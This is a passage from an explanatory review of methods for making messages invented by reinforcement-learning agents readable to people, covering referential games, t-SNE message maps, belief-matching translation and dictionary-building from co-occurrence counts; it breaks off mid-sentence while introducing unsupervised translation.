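# Human-readable interfaces for messages that AI agents invent: labelled maps, shared embedding spaces and sketches

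## Agents that invent their own messages

Emergent communication is a message code that software agents develop during training because it helps them with a task. The agents are usually neural networks that learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive a numerical reward when the task goes well, and adjust so that rewarded actions become more likely. Nobody gives them a code in advance or tells them what any message means. The resulting codes often work very well, but people usually cannot read them. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) include communication between agents and people among the field's basic goals, but warn that encouraging agents to communicate does not by itself produce anything like a human language. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) still listed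 the interpretation of these codes as a notable gap.

Messages are useful when one agent knows something that another needs. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a riddle. Each day a warden picks one of a hundred prisoners at random and puts that prisoner in a room with a light bulb, which the prisoner may switch on or off. The prisoners go free if one of them correctly announces that all have visited the room, and die if the announcement is wrong. They may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot talk afterwards. Each prisoner sees only a small part of what the group sees, and the bulb is their only way to share it.

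In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, Chauhan and Bera (2026) measured how much messages help simulated robots. In one task, an aerial observer sees which of four sectors holds a goal, and a ground vehicle that cannot see the goal must drive there. Pairs that learned a code succeeded 98.3% of the time, while pairs trained without a channel never succeeded and the best hand-written controller without messages succeeded 24.2% of the time. In another task, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles, and messages added nothing because each robot could already feel through the object where its partner was heading. A third task, in which two arms moved a shared object and only one could see the target, is evidence against the idea that agents trained on reward will learn a code whenever one would help. A hand-written two-bit message raised success from 49% to 94%, but agents that learned their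 own two-bit code reached only 56%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over sending no messages.

### One game, three images, six codes

The standard setting for studying such codes goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts his example, in which a sexton knows what the British troops are doing and must tell Paul Revere. He hangs two lanterns in the belfry if the troops are approaching by sea, one if by land, and none if they have stayed put. Lewis called this a signalling problem, in which one party sees the state of the world, the other acts, and both want the act to fit the state.

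A referential game is the same problem with pictures. A sender sees a target and sends a message, and a receiver must pick the target from several candidates. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had neural networks play it with photographs of 463 everyday concepts, two photographs at a time. A version with three images (a dog, a truck, an apple) and three symbols (a, b, c) is small enough to follow by hand:

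1. The game picks one image at random as the target, say the dog, and shows it to the sender.
2. The sender picks a symbol. Before training the choice is random. Say it is b.
3. The receiver sees b and all three images in shuffled order, and picks one.
4. If the receiver picks the dog, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.
5. After a win, training makes both agents' choices more likely next time.

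*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a simple learning rule that shows how that can be enough to create meaning. The sender keeps one urn for each image, and each urn starts with one ball per symbol. The receiver keeps one urn for each symbol, with one ball per image. Each player draws a ball from the urn for the image or symbol it sees, and after a win each puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. Suppose that in the first round the sender sees the dog and sends b, and the receiver picks the dog. The sender's chance of choosing b for the dog rises from 1/3 to 2/4, and so does the receiver's chance of answering b with the dog. The players are now more likely to win this way again, and each such win makes the same choices more likely.

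The code that emerges can also be mediocre. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that under this rule the expected payoff rises on average and settles, but may settle below the maximum. In the three-image game, a and b might both come to stand for the dog, leaving c to cover the truck and the apple. The dog rounds then always succeed and the others succeed half the time, for an overall score of 2/3. They proved that codes of this kind emerge with positive probability.

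Suppose, though, that learning goes well and ends with b for the dog, c for the truck and a for the apple. The agents now win every round. They would also win every round with a for the dog, b for the truck and c for the apple. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such one-to-one codes, and all of them are perfect. The same holds for imperfect codes. Write σ(m | i) for the probability that the sender sends symbol m for image i, and ρ(i | m) for the probability that the receiver answers m by picking i. Then

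$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i}\sum_{m}\sigma(m \mid i)\,\rho(i \mid m).$$

Any renaming of the symbols, if applied identically to both agents, only reorders the terms in the sum, so its value stays the same. A reward that depends only on success therefore gives the agents no reason to prefer one naming to another. Lewis included this arbitrariness in his definition of a convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a regularity counts as a convention only if some alternative regularity could have done the job. For example, Revere's signal would have worked just as well with one lantern for the sea and two for the land.

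So a person cannot tell what the symbol b means from the symbol itself, and neither can another agent. Suppose two pairs are trained separately, each reaches a perfect code, and they then exchange receivers. If all six codes are equally likely, the two pairs agree completely one time in six, and average success across all possible exchanges is 1/3, the same as blind guessing. Cope (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, therefore expects strangers to cooperate only if they happen to have learned the same code. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) presents a method for training agents to cooperate with strangers, which looks for strategies that still work when a partner has made the arbitrary choices differently. ("Zero-shot" describes a test on messages, situations or partners that were absent from training.) *Grounded Joint-Attention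 Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still treats tasks with several equally good but incompatible solutions as the hard case.

If two codes differ only in the names they give to the same meanings, a translation table can fix the mismatch. The codes that Chauhan and Bera obtained from 25 separate training runs of the observer and the vehicle differed in more than names. Agents from the same run succeeded 98.0% of the time and agents from different runs 14.4%, and the best relabelling they could construct left at least 77% of that gap. One likely reason is that the messages mixed the sector of the goal with the direction in which the vehicle had to steer, and such mixtures can differ from run to run.

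Agents built by Lazaridou and colleagues also developed a successful code that would disappoint a reader, because it made so few distinctions. One type of sender had up to 100 symbols available but used only two, and still won 99% of its games. Two symbols could be enough because the sender saw both photographs and only had to indicate one of them. The symbols seemed to separate roughly living from non-living things, so a dictionary of the code would have two entries rather than 463 names.

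Invented messages are less arbitrary when some take more effort to send than others and some meanings come up more often. In *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021), separately trained agents can coordinate at their first meeting under these conditions, because an efficient code gives the most common meaning the message that takes the least effort, much as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. This doesn't help when all messages take equal effort and all meanings are equally common, as in the three-image game.

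### What the messages are made of

An agent's message space is the set of all messages it can send, and the shape of that space affects what people can later do with it. The simplest messages are one-hot, meaning each is a list of numbers with a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. The three symbols above would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Any two of them are √2 apart, so each symbol is equally far from all the others.

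A bit-string message may have any pattern of 1s and 0s, so three positions give eight possible messages and n positions give 2ⁿ. The strings 000 and 001 differ in only one position, but in a simple referential game nothing rewards the agents for giving them related meanings. Continuous messages are lists of arbitrary real numbers, such as (0.31, −0.72). Zaiem and Bennequin point out that these are easier to train, because small changes in a message produce small changes in the outcome that the learning algorithm can use. However, according to *On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (2023), continuous messages can hold the most information but lack properties that people can interpret.

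Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) proved in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* that one-hot messages are an optimal set for a noisy channel if all mistakes are equally serious, all messages are equally frequent, and there are as many messages as dimensions. Real tasks rarely meet these conditions. If mistaking a dog for a cat is less serious than mistaking it for a truck, it makes sense to put the dog and cat messages close together, so that noise causes the less serious mistake more often. This is possible with prototype messages, which are a fixed number of vectors with adjustable positions in a continuous space, but not with one-hot messages.

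### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector that stands for a word, an image or a message, placed so that similar things lie close together. Language software has long represented words this way. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors **u** and **v**:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert} = \frac{u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 + \dots + u_nv_n}{\sqrt{u_1^2+\dots+u_n^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_n^2}}.$$

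It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

In a two-dimensional example, "cat" is at (4, 3), "dog" at (3, 4) and "truck" at (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5, so the cosine formula gives (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for cat and dog, (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28 for cat and truck, and (12 − 12)/25 = 0 for dog and truck. Moving "cat" out to (8, 6) changes none of these values, because the cosine depends only on direction. Two different one-hot messages always have a cosine of 0, so they can't show degrees of resemblance. Real embeddings may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and researchers use methods such as t-SNE to flatten them into a picture.

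A space can be well ordered and still be unreadable. Rotating all three vectors in the example by 90 degrees moves every word but leaves every cosine the same. This is the continuous form of the renaming problem. Agents may place their messages for cats and dogs side by side, but an observer still cannot tell which region of the space is about animals. The observer needs something that ties the messages to meanings supplied by people or the world, such as labels, sentences or images. Researchers call this grounding.

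### Reading, sending, and sending something new

A person may want to do three things with such agents. The first is reading, which means correctly working out what an agent's message conveys. The second is sending a message in the agents' own code and having an agent act on it correctly. The third is sending a message the agents have never encountered, such as a word for an object absent from their training. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others, and two-way understanding requires both reading and sending to work between the same people and agents.

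Two agents can communicate accurately without using words in the same way. Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition*, trained pairs in which one agent always spoke and the other always listened, then swapped the roles. On a set of simple shapes, accuracy was 93–97% in the trained roles and about 20% in the untrained ones. When each agent also practised both roles by itself, accuracy exceeded 96% in both arrangements, but the same word still went with different attributes depending on which agent was speaking. A dictionary compiled from the messages an agent sends could therefore mislead a person who uses it to address that agent.

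Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, found the same split in agents that share nothing except the signal and the reward. Suppose agent A uses a signal for state 1 and B responds correctly, while B uses the same signal for state 2 and A responds correctly. With only these two agents, every round succeeds and nothing reveals that they mean different things by the signal. When a third agent talks to both, each listener hears the signal from two speakers, so it can respond correctly to both only if they mean the same thing by it. In their experiments, shared meanings were sure to emerge only when at least three agents all interacted with one another, and agents with mismatched meanings failed to coordinate with newcomers. One person working with one agent is in the two-player case, so a perfect score is weak evidence that they share meanings.

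New messages are harder still. Tucker and colleagues trained agents on eight classes of photograph and held back two. When listeners that used one-hot messages received the label of a familiar class, they picked the right image of two in 96% of trials. With the label of a held-back class, they scored 50%, which is chance. The trained speaker got the listener to 69% when it described the held-back classes with its own messages, so the unfamiliar pictures were only part of the problem. New combinations of familiar parts can also fail. In the standard signalling models that Freeborn examines, the receiver learns a response to each whole message and attaches no separate meaning to the parts. A person who has worked out the signals for "red" and "dress" therefore cannot count on being understood when pairing "red" with something else.

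Researchers have taken three approaches to making invented messages readable. Some decode the messages after training. *Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) recovered a dictionary from trained agents and used parts of it to write messages that the receiver understood over 78% of the time. Others train the messages towards human language, as Lazaridou and colleagues did by having the sender alternate between playing the game and learning to name photographs. A third group has agents communicate in a form that people can already read, mainly drawings, whose strokes the training algorithm can adjust.

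## Labelled maps of agent messages

The least intrusive approach is to study the agents' messages after training. The training does not have to change, so the agents play as well as before, and an observer can apply the method to agents that somebody else trained. This is much easier when the agents use a small set of distinct messages. A person can examine 16 messages one by one, but continuous messages may never repeat, so there may be no fixed set to examine.

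In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) mapped situations that trained agents had been in and coloured each one by the message sent in it. The map offers a way to inspect the agents' code. The study also tested it for sending messages, by having a person use it to choose messages on behalf of one agent.

### The agents and their vocabulary

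Every agent in this design broadcasts to all the others, as in a chat room. At each step of the task:

1. A neural network turns the agent's observation into a vector.
2. A second network turns that vector into scores, and the highest scores fix the message. In a one-hot message, the position with the highest score gets the 1. In a bit string, two scores compete for each bit.
3. The agent computes how much weight to give each broadcast message, a mechanism called self-attention, and adds the messages up with those weights.
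4. The agent picks an action from this sum, its own observation vector, the weights and its own message scores.

If the agents send the raw scores instead, their messages are continuous, so Li and colleagues could compare message types within one architecture. All agents run identical copies of the networks and share one code, so an observer needs only one dictionary for the whole team. Lovering and Pavlick's agents, by contrast, used words whose meaning changed with the speaker.

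In the predator-prey task, four predator agents chase four prey on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. A capture earns 10 points but requires at least two predators next to the prey. An attempt by a lone predator carries a penalty of 0.5 points, and every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Each predator sees two squares in every direction, but Li and colleagues removed the other predators from its view, so a predator beside a prey can learn only from messages whether help has arrived.

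They tested two other tasks. In the first, five agents drawn at random from a larger group must each pull a different one of five levers. If each agent chooses at random, they pull on average 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 67%, of the levers. In the second, three two-legged robots carry a package together.

| Task | Continuous messages | Bit strings | One-hot messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | Best | Improve with length; 32 bits is the best discrete code | Not far behind; decline beyond 128 messages |
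| Predator-prey | Best | Catch up with continuous messages at 32 bits | Slightly better than bit strings with equally many messages |
| Carrying a package | Poor with 4 numbers, much better with 8 or more | Worst overall; decline with length | About as good as continuous; best with 32 messages, worse than no messages at 256 |

A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible messages. Li and colleagues point out that this is far more than a person could learn, since a native English speaker knows around 20,000 words. So in two of the three tasks, the best discrete code was too large for anyone to inspect in full. For the map, they used 4-bit strings in predator-prey, which give 16 messages, although returns in that task generally rose with a larger vocabulary. In practice, somebody has to choose a small vocabulary before training starts, even though decoding a finished code doesn't itself affect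 training.

### How t-SNE places the points

A predator's observation is a list of numbers too long to plot. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, turns each such list into a point on a plane and tries to keep neighbours together. It begins by converting distances into probabilities. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between points *i* and *j* in the original data, the probability that *i* would pick *j* as its neighbour is

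$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

If a point has three others at distances 1, 1 and 3, and σ is 1, the probabilities are about 49.5%, 49.5% and 0.9%, so the distant point hardly counts. The user sets the perplexity, which is roughly how many close neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts the width σ for each point to match. The perplexity in this example is about 2.1, because the point has two close neighbours and the third adds very little.

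The algorithm then gives every point a starting position on the plane and measures similarity there with a curve that falls off more slowly, in proportion to 1/(1 + distance²). It moves the points to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of similarities. *openTSNE* (Poličar, Stražar and Zupan, 2024) compares the process to particles that attract and repel one another until the forces balance. Two points attract each other if they are too far apart on the map compared with the data, and repel each other if they are too close.

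The resulting map shows fairly reliably which points are neighbours, but it is unreliable for almost everything else. Adding 100 to each squared distance in the example changes the distances to 10.05, 10.05 and 10.44. Every exponential in the formula shrinks by the same factor, which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. The third point was three times as far away as the others and is now only 4% farther, yet t-SNE treats the two cases identically. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that any map with clear clusters could also have come from data whose clusters barely separate.

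They also proved that if all points are almost equally far apart, tiny changes in the distances can produce any map t-SNE can draw. Different one-hot messages are exactly equally far apart, so although a t-SNE map would gather the copies of each message into a clump, the arrangement of the clumps would mean nothing. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by mapping the observations and using the messages only to colour the points.

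In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) demonstrated other distortions with made-up data. Because σ adapts to local density, two clusters came out about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other. Three clusters of 50 points looked equally spaced at low perplexities, although one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed these distances well, but when each cluster had 200 points, no perplexity they tried did. A set of 500 random points formed convincing clumps at a perplexity of 2.

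### Adding a new observation

To use the map during a game, a person has to place the agent's current observation on it. t-SNE has no formula for placing new points, because it only finds positions for the points it started with. Poličar and colleagues compute the new point's neighbour probabilities among the old points, then adjust its position while keeping the old points fixed. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, used a simpler method. They put the new point at the median map position of the ten points most similar to it in the original data.

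Both methods place a new point on the map even when it resembles nothing already there. The ten nearest points may all be far away, and the neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however distant the neighbours are. The point for a predator in a situation absent from the recordings would still appear among coloured points, and nothing would warn a person that the colours were a poor guide.

An ordinary t-SNE map can also easily hide unusual points. Bergam and colleagues mapped 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, and t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest. Principal component analysis, an older method that projects data onto the directions in which they vary most, separated most of the frauds from the other records.

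### How people read such maps

t-SNE is a sensible choice for the job that Li and colleagues gave their human player. In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had people use maps made by twelve methods. One task was to select the cluster that a marked point belonged to, which is close to what a person does before choosing a message. t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP, gave the best results on this task and on finding the clusters. Other methods did better when people compared the density of clusters.

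Many researchers use these maps for more than that. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis, 75 of which used t-SNE. They found that researchers often use t-SNE and UMAP to compare distances and densities, which neither method preserves. Over 40% of the papers gave no reason for choosing their method. The problem persisted in papers published after the well-known warnings, and some of the 12 practitioners they interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticise a less familiar method. Jeon and colleagues do consider t-SNE suitable for spotting outliers, partly because people did well at this in Xia and colleagues' study. For extreme outliers, this is hard to reconcile with Bergam and colleagues' proof that t-SNE cannot show them far from the other points.

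The thesis chapter *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* describes an experiment in which 127 people judged whether a flat map and a moving view that does not warp distances showed the same data. In trials with three clusters, people recognised matches less often as the clusters got farther apart if the map was made with t-SNE, and more often if it was made with UMAP. In one example, t-SNE had split a single cluster in two. Such a split could mislead someone reading a map of agent messages into looking for a difference in meaning where the data have none.

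None of these people were reading agent messages. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) points out that such studies are uncommon for any kind of data.

### A person speaks for one predator

The procedure that Li and colleagues designed has five steps:

1. Run the trained agents and record each observation with the message that the agent sent.
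2. Map the observations with t-SNE. The messages play no part in the layout.
3. Colour each point by its message and add the message as a text label.
4. During a new game, place one agent's current observation on the map, marked with a red cross.
5. Let a person look at the points around the cross and pick the most probable message, which the agent then broadcasts.

Points in the same cluster tended to have the same colour, so there was usually a sensible choice. The person chose messages for one predator while the trained network chose them for the other three. Over 20 episodes, the team did slightly worse than when the network chose all the messages and better than when that one predator's messages were random. The network and random results were averaged over 200 episodes each, so if returns vary equally under all three conditions, the human average is √10 (about 3.2) times as uncertain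 as the other two. Li and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

The advantage over random messages shows that teammates responded usefully to what the person sent. Li and colleagues also take it as evidence that discrete messages are interpretable. That is a much stronger conclusion, because the person could play the game without knowing what a message such as 0110 means. The person's task was to guess which message the trained agent would have sent. In this architecture the message depends only on the agent's current observation, so copying the message from similar past observations works whenever small changes in the observation leave the message unchanged. A program could do this by looking up the nearest recorded observations, without a map or a person. If someone renamed all 16 messages and adjusted the listeners to match, the person would do exactly as well with the new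 labels.

For the same reason, the experiment gives little evidence of whether a person can tell the agents something new. At best, the person could match a message that the network would have sent anyway. In a harder test, the person would see a prey outside the agent's field of view, and the measure would be whether the teammates went after it. The map might help, since the person could find a recorded situation in which an agent was near such a prey and send the message that agent sent.

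The paper also did not test reading, and a map that works for sending may be poor for reading. Suppose the observations form 32 clusters, each with a single colour, and each of the 16 messages covers two clusters. A person who knows the cluster knows exactly which message to send, but a person who receives a message can only narrow the situation down to two clusters, which may have nothing in common. In the paper's closest equivalent to a reading test, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an agent's action from the agent's message, and the predictions were least accurate for one-hot messages.

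The way agents combine messages makes them even harder to read. Suppose a predator gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two teammates' messages, 1001 and 0011. The weighted sum is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), which is also the sum for 1011 and 0001. A dictionary with 16 entries describes what each agent broadcasts, but listeners act on mixtures that may not appear in it. The weights matter too. When Li and colleagues forced them all to be equal, returns fell much more with discrete messages than with continuous ones.

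### Starting from the messages instead

Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, mapped the messages themselves and then looked at what was happening when agents sent them. Someone trying to read the messages needs to work in the same direction, from the message to the situation.

Lin and colleagues train their agents in a way that ties messages to what the agents see, so interpreting the messages is not purely a matter of decoding a finished code. Each agent has an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and learns to rebuild the input from the compressed version. The agent broadcasts the compressed version of its current view, and the agents learn from reward how to act on the messages they receive. In one task, two agents on a 10 × 10 grid each see only a 3 × 3 patch, and they earn a reward of 1 if the red door opens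 before the blue one. Agents with autoencoders averaged 0.984, compared with 0.174 for agents that learned their messages from reward and 0.123 for agents without a channel. Using reward to train the messages on top of the autoencoder worsened results in two of the three tasks and made little difference in the third.

The messages in the door task had 10 bits, so 1,024 were possible. Lin and colleagues collected about 4,096 messages from ten episodes, mapped them with t-SNE and grouped them with DBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of points, and any point with at least that many points within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, which also includes any other points within the radius of those core points. The remaining points count as noise. The user does not have to choose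 the number of clusters in advance. However, t-SNE evens out differences in density, so clusters that DBSCAN finds on a t-SNE map need checking against the original messages.

Lin and colleagues then looked at the game images for each cluster. One cluster came from moments when neither agent could see a door, and another from moments when the red door was open. A person who received a message from the second cluster could reasonably conclude that it was time to open the blue door.

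These matches are promising examples, but they do not measure how well a person could read the messages. A test would have to show people new messages without the images and ask them what was happening. (Later work did ask people to guess an unlabelled message from its place on a map, but the map was of English words.) Lin and colleagues do have evidence that listeners use the messages. Over 256 episodes, the choices of the agent responsible for the blue door became much less random as soon as the red door opened. The agent evidently received the information, but this does not show which messages carried it. Lin and colleagues also note that their agents may use different symbols for the same things because each trains its own autoencoder. An observer may therefore need a separate map for every agent, whereas Li and colleagues needed one for the whole team.

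### Tools for checking a map

*t-viSNE* (2020) is an interactive program that shows how much mismatch between the map and the original data remains at each point after t-SNE has finished. A person reading Li and colleagues' map could use it to see which neighbourhoods not to trust.

Repeating the mapping also helps. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. For some datasets the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, and taking each point's median position recovered real clusters. But agreement between runs does not prove that a pattern is real, because on structureless random data the runs were almost identical and all showed the same false dense patches. Adding 1% or 5% noise to the data before each run reduced such artefacts with little effect on the map's quality.

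Some newer tools for teams of learning agents combine a map with other views. *MARLens* (2024), built for agents that control traffic lights, shows a map of the states in each episode beside a diagram of which agents' features affect which other agents' decisions. Li and colleagues' map would benefit from a similar diagram, because its colours show only what an agent sent, not what its teammates did in response.

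## Dictionaries and translators for an existing code

Li and colleagues' map lets a person copy an agent's choice of message without learning what the message means. Dictionaries and translators are meant to give the meaning in words, also without changing the agents' training. The main obstacle is that nobody speaks both the agents' language and a human one, so there are no translated texts to learn from.

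### Messages that create the same belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, translated between agents' messages and human language by comparing the effects of messages on a listener. Two messages count as translations of each other if they would give a listener the same belief about the speaker's situation. The test works even when one message is a list of 64 numbers and the other is an English phrase. It requires records of agents playing a game with each other and of people playing the same game with each other, but agents and people never have to play together.

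Write *b*(*s* | *z*) for how probable the listener thinks it is, after message *z*, that the speaker is in situation *s*. This belief depends on how often speakers send *z* in each situation and on what the listener can see. The score for translating *z* as *z′* is

$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s} b(s\mid z)\,\log\frac{b(s\mid z)}{b(s\mid z')}\right].$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical beliefs and grows as they differ. The expectation averages this divergence over the situations in which speakers are likely to use the messages. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest score.

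In a version of an example from the paper, the speaker sees a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon, and the human language has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides. Suppose the messages create these beliefs:

| Message | Triangle | Hexagon | Octagon | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's message | 5% | 90% | 5% | |
| "many" | 5% | 40% | 55% | 0.61 |
| "few" | 90% | 5% | 5% | 2.46 |

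Matching beliefs gives the translation "many". But suppose the listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. "Many" makes the listener think a small shape is slightly more likely, so they pull the wrong lever. "Few" would have led them to the right lever, but by giving them a false belief. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

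They also proved that in games with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1, a listener who acts on its best guess loses at most √(2*q*) of the reward on average because of the translation. This limit is useful only when the translation is very close. In the example it is about 1.1, more than the maximum reward, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would take a score of 0.005 or lower.

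A simpler method is to pick the phrase people use most often in the situations where agents send the message. This favours common phrases, whereas belief matching can pick a rare one that fits better. *Translating Neuralese* compares the two methods on games about colours, photographs of birds, and two cars that must cross paths without seeing each other. In each test, a listener received a translated message and guessed which of two situations the speaker was in, so chance is 50%. Results for the simpler method are in brackets:

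| Game | Agent to agent | Agent to person | Person to agent | Person to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 100% | 86% (72%) | 73% (70%) | 83% |
| Birds | 95% | 75% (57%) | 60% (55%) | 77% |
| Driving | 85% | 57% (45%) | 61% (45%) | 77% |

No live person took part in these tests. A program fitted to human data took the place of the human listener, and it agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games. The human speakers' messages came from existing descriptions and recorded games.

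For colours and birds, translating agent messages into human language worked better than the reverse. The simulated listener did slightly better with translated agent messages about colours than with people's own words. In the driving game, translation worked poorly in both directions. Andreas and colleagues replayed recorded human drives and gave the agent in the other car translations of the human driver's messages. The completion rate was 67% with belief matching and 64% with random translations, so it is weak evidence of whether the agent understood the messages.

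The dictionary contains only phrases that people have already used, such as the 50 most common two-word phrases in the bird descriptions. In *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations*, Andreas and Klein (2017) found simple transformations of message vectors that correspond to "not", "and" and "or". A person might therefore be able to turn the message for "red" into one for "not red", even if "not red" isn't in the dictionary.

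### Counting what goes with what

Lipinski and colleagues built their dictionary without human players, by counting how often each message occurred with each feature of what the sender saw. Their agents play a game about positions in a shuffled list of 60 numbers. The sender sees five neighbouring places with the target blanked out, such as 4, 3, _, 16, 13. The receiver sees the whole list and must pick the target from five candidates. Because the sender doesn't know the target, it has to convey something like "the number after 3". Each message has three symbols from a set of 26.

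The measure of association is normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For a message *m* and a feature *c*,

$$\text{NPMI}(m,c)=\frac{\log_2\dfrac{p(m,c)}{p(m)\,p(c)}}{-\log_2 p(m,c)}.$$

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 1 if a message and a feature always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. For example, say that in 6,000 rounds the number 15 is just left of the target 100 times, the sender uses the message 12-16-14 80 times, and both happen in the same round 60 times. By chance they would coincide about 80 × 100/6,000 ≈ 1.3 times. The probabilities are 0.0133 for the message, 0.0167 for the feature and 0.01 for both, so NPMI is log₂(45)/log₂(100) ≈ 0.83. This is above a cut-off of 0.5, so the dictionary gains the entry "12-16-14: 15 is just left of the target".

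The method also looks for meanings in parts of messages. It first finds parts that correspond to a particular number, then checks whether the rest of the message corresponds to a position. One pair of agents used 0-2 for the number 18 and an initial 7 for "two places to the right of", so 7-0-2 meant the target was two places to the right of 18.

To test the dictionaries, Lipinski and colleagues had a program write messages from them and send these to the receivers. Random guessing would score 20%, and the agents themselves scored above 98%. Messages assembled from a number part and a position part averaged 30%, and the 78% mentioned earlier was the best pair's result. Only about a quarter of pairs had position parts. Whole messages that gave a number and its position reached 36%. Accuracy was highest, at 90%, on messages for targets at or next to the ends of the list, but these were only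 about 1% of the messages. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

They suggest the scores may be low because the meaning of a part depends on the rest of the message or on nearby numbers.

Simple counting also tends to assign a symbol the meaning of its neighbours. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, deal with this using an algorithm called CSAR, which removes each pair of form and meaning from the records once it has found it. Suppose "s" describes a square, "st" a square with a cross, and "ct" a circle with a cross. CSAR might first match "t" with the cross. Deleting both leaves "s" with a square twice and "c" with a circle once, so the remaining matches are clear. CSAR scores pairs by mutual information, which also takes account of cases where the form or the meaning is absent.

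Nobody knows the true vocabulary of an agent code, so Boldt and Mortensen checked CSAR on artificial codes and human language. In photograph captions, it matched "cat" with cats and "skier" with a person and skis. Its weaker matches included "sink" with toothbrushes, which often appear in the same photograph as sinks.

In one of the agent codes that Boldt and Mortensen analysed, each meaning was spread over the equivalent of eight equally common forms, and each form was spread over about three meanings. They point out that training penalises ambiguity but not synonyms. Such a code should be easier to write than to read, because a sender needs only one good form per meaning, while a reader must know all of them. They did not test this by sending messages to the agents.

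### Rules from fixed positions

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* looks for positions in a message that stay the same whenever an image has a certain property. Suppose red shapes produce the messages 5-2-7 and 5-2-9, and blue shapes produce 5-4-7 and 5-4-9. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Group the messages by a property of the image, here its colour.
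2. Find the positions that never change within a group. For red these are 5 in first place and 2 in second, and for blue 5 in first place and 4 in second.
3. If several positions go together, record them as a combination.
4. Discard positions that are the same in every group. The initial 5 goes, which leaves 2 for red and 4 for blue.

The properties can be basic, such as a shape, or derived, such as whether both shapes are filled. A single exception breaks a rule, so in a test with pictures of two shapes, the researchers discarded any message that made up less than 15% of a speaker's messages for a given combination of shapes and arrangement.

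In one version of this test, the messages had ten symbols, seven of which never changed. In each of the other three positions, two different filled shapes both produced a 10, and nothing showed which shape was meant. No position depended on how the shapes were arranged, although arrangement was one of only three properties that defined a picture. This probably helps explain why listeners picked the right picture only 24% of the time.

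The rules are better for predicting messages than for reading them. Two filled squares always produced a 10 in the last place, but so did two filled circles, so a reader cannot tell from that symbol alone which pair produced it.

The agents succeeded about 95% of the time on photographs of people, animals and round objects, but one speaker seemed to use whole messages as labels, including one for skateboarding. The rules for such a code are little more than a list of messages. The study did not test whether listeners understood messages that a person or program had written from the rules.

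### English without paired examples

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, produced full English sentences. They recorded messages from agents playing referential games with photographs and collected English captions from the same image collection, but never told the translator which caption belonged with which message. The method adapts software for translating between human languages:

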